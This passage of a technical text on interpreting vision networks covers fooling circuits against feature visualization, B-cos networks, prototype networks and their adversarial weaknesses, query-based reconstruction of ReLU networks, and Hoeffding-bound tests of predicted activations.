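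Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were close enough to photographs to stop their fooling circuit from working. They reused the classifier they had trained to recognize visualizations of Inception-V1. Without retraining, it separated the ResNet-50's visualizations from photographs with 99.19 per cent accuracy, so the fooling circuit would work on this network too.

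Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced a bird species classifier's accuracy from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent.

### B-cos networks

A B-cos unit multiplies the length of its input by a power of the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the input and its weights:

$$f(x) = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta).$$

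With $B = 1$ and weights of length 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger $B$ penalizes poor alignment. When the input and weights are 60 degrees apart, the response is half the input's length for $B = 1$ and a quarter of it for $B = 2$. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that the response can't exceed the input's length, and equals it only when the input and weights point in the same direction.

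For a first-layer unit, this makes the maximizer very informative. On a ball of inputs, the maximizer points along the weights, and since the user already knows $B$, it determines the whole function. Even on a box, the maximizer can reveal the ratio of the weights. On the unit square, the affine unit $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ has its maximizer at $(1,1)$, which doesn't reveal the sizes of the weights. A B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and weights in the same ratio has its maximizer at about $(1, 0.23)$, because raising $x_2$ further would make the input too poorly aligned with the weights. If the maximizer is $(1,t)$ with $t < 1$, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is $t/(2+t^2)$, which here gives 0.11. Once the smaller weight is at least a third of the larger, the maximizer is always $(1,1)$.

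In deeper layers, the weights align with the previous layer's activity instead of the pixels. *B-cos Networks* (2022) argues that training extends this alignment through the whole network, because the output can reach its upper bound only if the units in every layer reach theirs. For the network to score a class highly, its weights must therefore align with patterns in that class's images. This is a reason to expect recognizable patterns, but a unit could still respond to two kinds of image, since earlier layers can turn a terrier and a van into similar activity.

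B-cos networks explain each response exactly in terms of pixels. For any given image, all the layers together act as one weighted sum of pixel values, and the user can display its weights. A ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that its weights don't generally show alignment. The weights in a B-cos network's sum change from image to image, however. Those for the terrier explain only the response to the terrier, so the user has to run the network on the van as well. B-cos networks seem to lose little accuracy, as their developers report ImageNet results similar to those of conventional designs.

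### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a classification by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. *COMIX* (2025), a recent method of this kind, draws on B-cos networks. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, first converts each image patch into a list of numbers $z$, its latent representation. A unit then scores the patch by its distance from a prototype $p$:

$$s = \log\frac{\|z-p\|+1}{\|z-p\|+\epsilon},$$

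where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. This is a radial function with a known profile, so at the prototype layer the user knows everything about it. The maximizer is easy to display too. Late in training, the developer moves each prototype onto the nearest patch representation from a training photograph of its class, so a patch of a real photograph attains the maximum.

The guarantee concerns distances between latent representations. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that patches can be close in latent space without looking alike. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a photograph. They changed pixel values by at most $8/255$ to move the match, and the prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the head had received. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. For 99.5 per cent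 of the photographs, they could make at least one prototype match another part of the image better than its original location.

Patches that look alike can also be far apart in latent space, even when nobody has designed a change to separate them. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the bird species, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. The network learned to use the compression artefacts, which people hardly notice. Its accuracy was 80.2 per cent on test images compressed in the same way and 44.8 per cent on the originals. The displayed prototypes showed birds, and a viewer could not tell from them that compression mattered.

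Both problems have partial remedies. Adversarial training reduced the share of photographs with a movable match from 99.5 to 34 per cent, but caused the large drop in accuracy already described. Randomly compressing training images of all species made the scores less erratic and raised accuracy on the originals to 76.3 per cent. ProtoPNet is designed to lose little accuracy, and the versions that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in the standard way correctly identified between 75.8 and 79.6 per cent of the birds.

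A Lipschitz-constrained network could in principle connect the latent space to the pixels by ensuring that very similar images have similar latent representations. But a viewer of a prototype relies on the converse, that similar latent representations come from similar images. The constraint doesn't ensure this, because a network can have a small Lipschitz constant and still map a head and a stomach to the same point. The certified radii are also too small at present. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by $8/255$ is a change of length 12.2, far beyond anything *LipNeXt* certifies.

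### The price of certainty about every input

If the network offers no useful guarantee, the user can measure more activations. Suppose a unit takes ten inputs between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, with distance measured by the largest change in any input. Dividing each side of the cube into five gives

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

smaller cubes with sides of 0.2. Every point is within 0.1 of the centre of its small cube, so measuring the activation at all the centres determines the unit to within 0.1 everywhere.

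No choice of inputs can guarantee this with fewer measurements. Each measurement covers the points within 0.1 of its input, which fill a cube of side 0.2. With even one fewer measurement, some input is more than 0.1 from every measured input. If every measurement returns 0.5, the activation at that input could be above 0.6 or below 0.4, so any prediction could be off by more than 0.1. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help, because all the results are the same.

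Ten million evaluations are feasible for a small network, but the number rises to about $10^{14}$ with 20 inputs and exceeds $10^{105{,}000}$ for a 224 × 224 colour image.

### Reconstructing a network from queries

That count assumes only a limit on slope. A user who knows that the unit is a ReLU network can do far better. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that one can recover many such networks completely from their outputs on well-chosen inputs.

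The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the impossibility proof illustrate this. Both are made of straight segments that meet at corners, where a neuron switches on or off. $f_1$ has corners at 0.5 and 0.8, and $f_2$ has corners at 0.2 and 0.5. A user can locate each corner to within a millionth in a few dozen evaluations by comparing the slopes between neighbouring measurements and repeatedly narrowing the interval in which the slope changes. The corners and the slopes between them determine the function. A single evaluation at 0.5 distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$, although their extremes are the same.

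With more inputs, the corners become surfaces. A first-layer neuron switches along a plane, whose equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a constant factor. A neuron in a later layer switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier neuron, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm finds corners along random lines, fits a plane near each one, and checks whether the plane continues far away. If it does, the neuron belongs to the first layer. The algorithm then works through the later layers in turn.

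The method recovers the network's architecture, weights and biases, apart from the order of neurons within a layer and a rescaling of weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. The proof requires a fully connected network in which the surfaces of connected neurons cross, and it excludes a negligible set of networks. Rolnick and Körding expect recovering the first layer to take only slightly more queries than the network has parameters, if all layers have the same width. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) gives a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons. If the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, among other conditions, a number of gradient queries proportional to $h\log(h/\delta)$ recovers the function exactly with probability $1-\delta$, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

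The impossibility theorems therefore reflect how little the extremes reveal about a unit, while other queries can reveal much more. In practice, however, reconstruction remains limited. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of small networks, including some trained on handwritten digits, and most of the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. Their algorithm doesn't work with pooling layers, which many image classifiers use, and it is very slow with convolutional layers. It also yields only a copy of the weights, and anyone who runs gradient ascent already has those.

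### Testing a prediction on random images

A user who can accept a small average error, instead of certainty about every input, can get a guarantee with far fewer measurements. The user first turns the visualization into a rule $g$ that predicts an activation for any image. For the mass of snouts, the rule might be "10 if the image shows a dog's face, otherwise 0". The user then draws $n$ images at random from the natural distribution and predicts all their activations before running the network on them.

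Divide each error by the unit's range, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Let $\bar{e}$ be the average error on the sample and $\mu$ the average over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr\big(|\bar{e} - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives a margin of

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

which is about 0.043 for $n = 1{,}000$. If the sample's average error is 0.05, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the true average is below 0.093. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does any property of $f$ such as smoothness. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

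The errors need a known upper limit, which a search for the maximizer can't establish. The user can set a cap in advance and count any higher activation as equal to the cap. The user can also predict only whether each activation is above or below a fixed value and score each prediction as 0 or 1.

A small average error can still be unimpressive. For the invented unit, suppose again that 1 per cent of natural photographs show dogs, 4 per cent show cars and the rest leave it at 0. The average errors, as fractions of the range, are:

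| Prediction | All photographs | Photographs with an activation above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| 10 for dogs, otherwise 0 | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| 10 for dogs, 6 for cars, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all photographs, the dog rule beats the constant guess by only 0.01, well within the margin for 1,000 images. The test would confirm that the rule's average error is small, but not that the visualization contributed anything. A second random sample, drawn from photographs in the upper part of the unit's range, would therefore help. In this example, running the network on about 20,000 photographs would yield 1,000 with an activation above 5. The dog rule's error on them would be about 0.48, with the same margin of 0.043, so the rule would clearly fail. The second sample would also expose a fooling circuit.

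A random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain about 40 cars, each with an error of 0.6, so the user would also find the cars by looking at the largest individual errors.

A large sample can still miss rare inputs. If the rule is completely wrong on one photograph in 10,000, this adds only 0.0001 to the average error, and a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such photograph. The bound on the average error limits how common large errors can be, but it can't rule out a serious error on a particular photograph. If the average is below 0.093, errors of 0.5 or more affect fewer than 19 per cent of photographs.

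The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. In a collection of street scenes where 40 per cent of photographs show cars, the dog rule's average error would be 0.24 instead of 0.024. The average error can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one. The user may not notice the change, as with the JPEG compression that nearly halved the bird classifier's accuracy. A Lipschitz-constrained network would limit the error added by small changes to the photographs. If a unit has a range of 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 under Euclidean distance, altering every photograph by a distance of up to 1 changes each activation by at most a tenth of the range, so the average error of the original predictions can rise by at most 0.1.

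Finally, the inequality applies only if the user fixed the rule before seeing the test results. A user who notices errors on cars and adds cars to the rule needs a fresh random sample, because the margin no longer holds on the same 1,000 images. A rule that lists the activations of those images, for example, would have no error on them but could be wrong about everything else. The user can still choose among several rules if they write them all down before the test and widen the margin, which grows from 0.043 to 0.058 for 20 rules.
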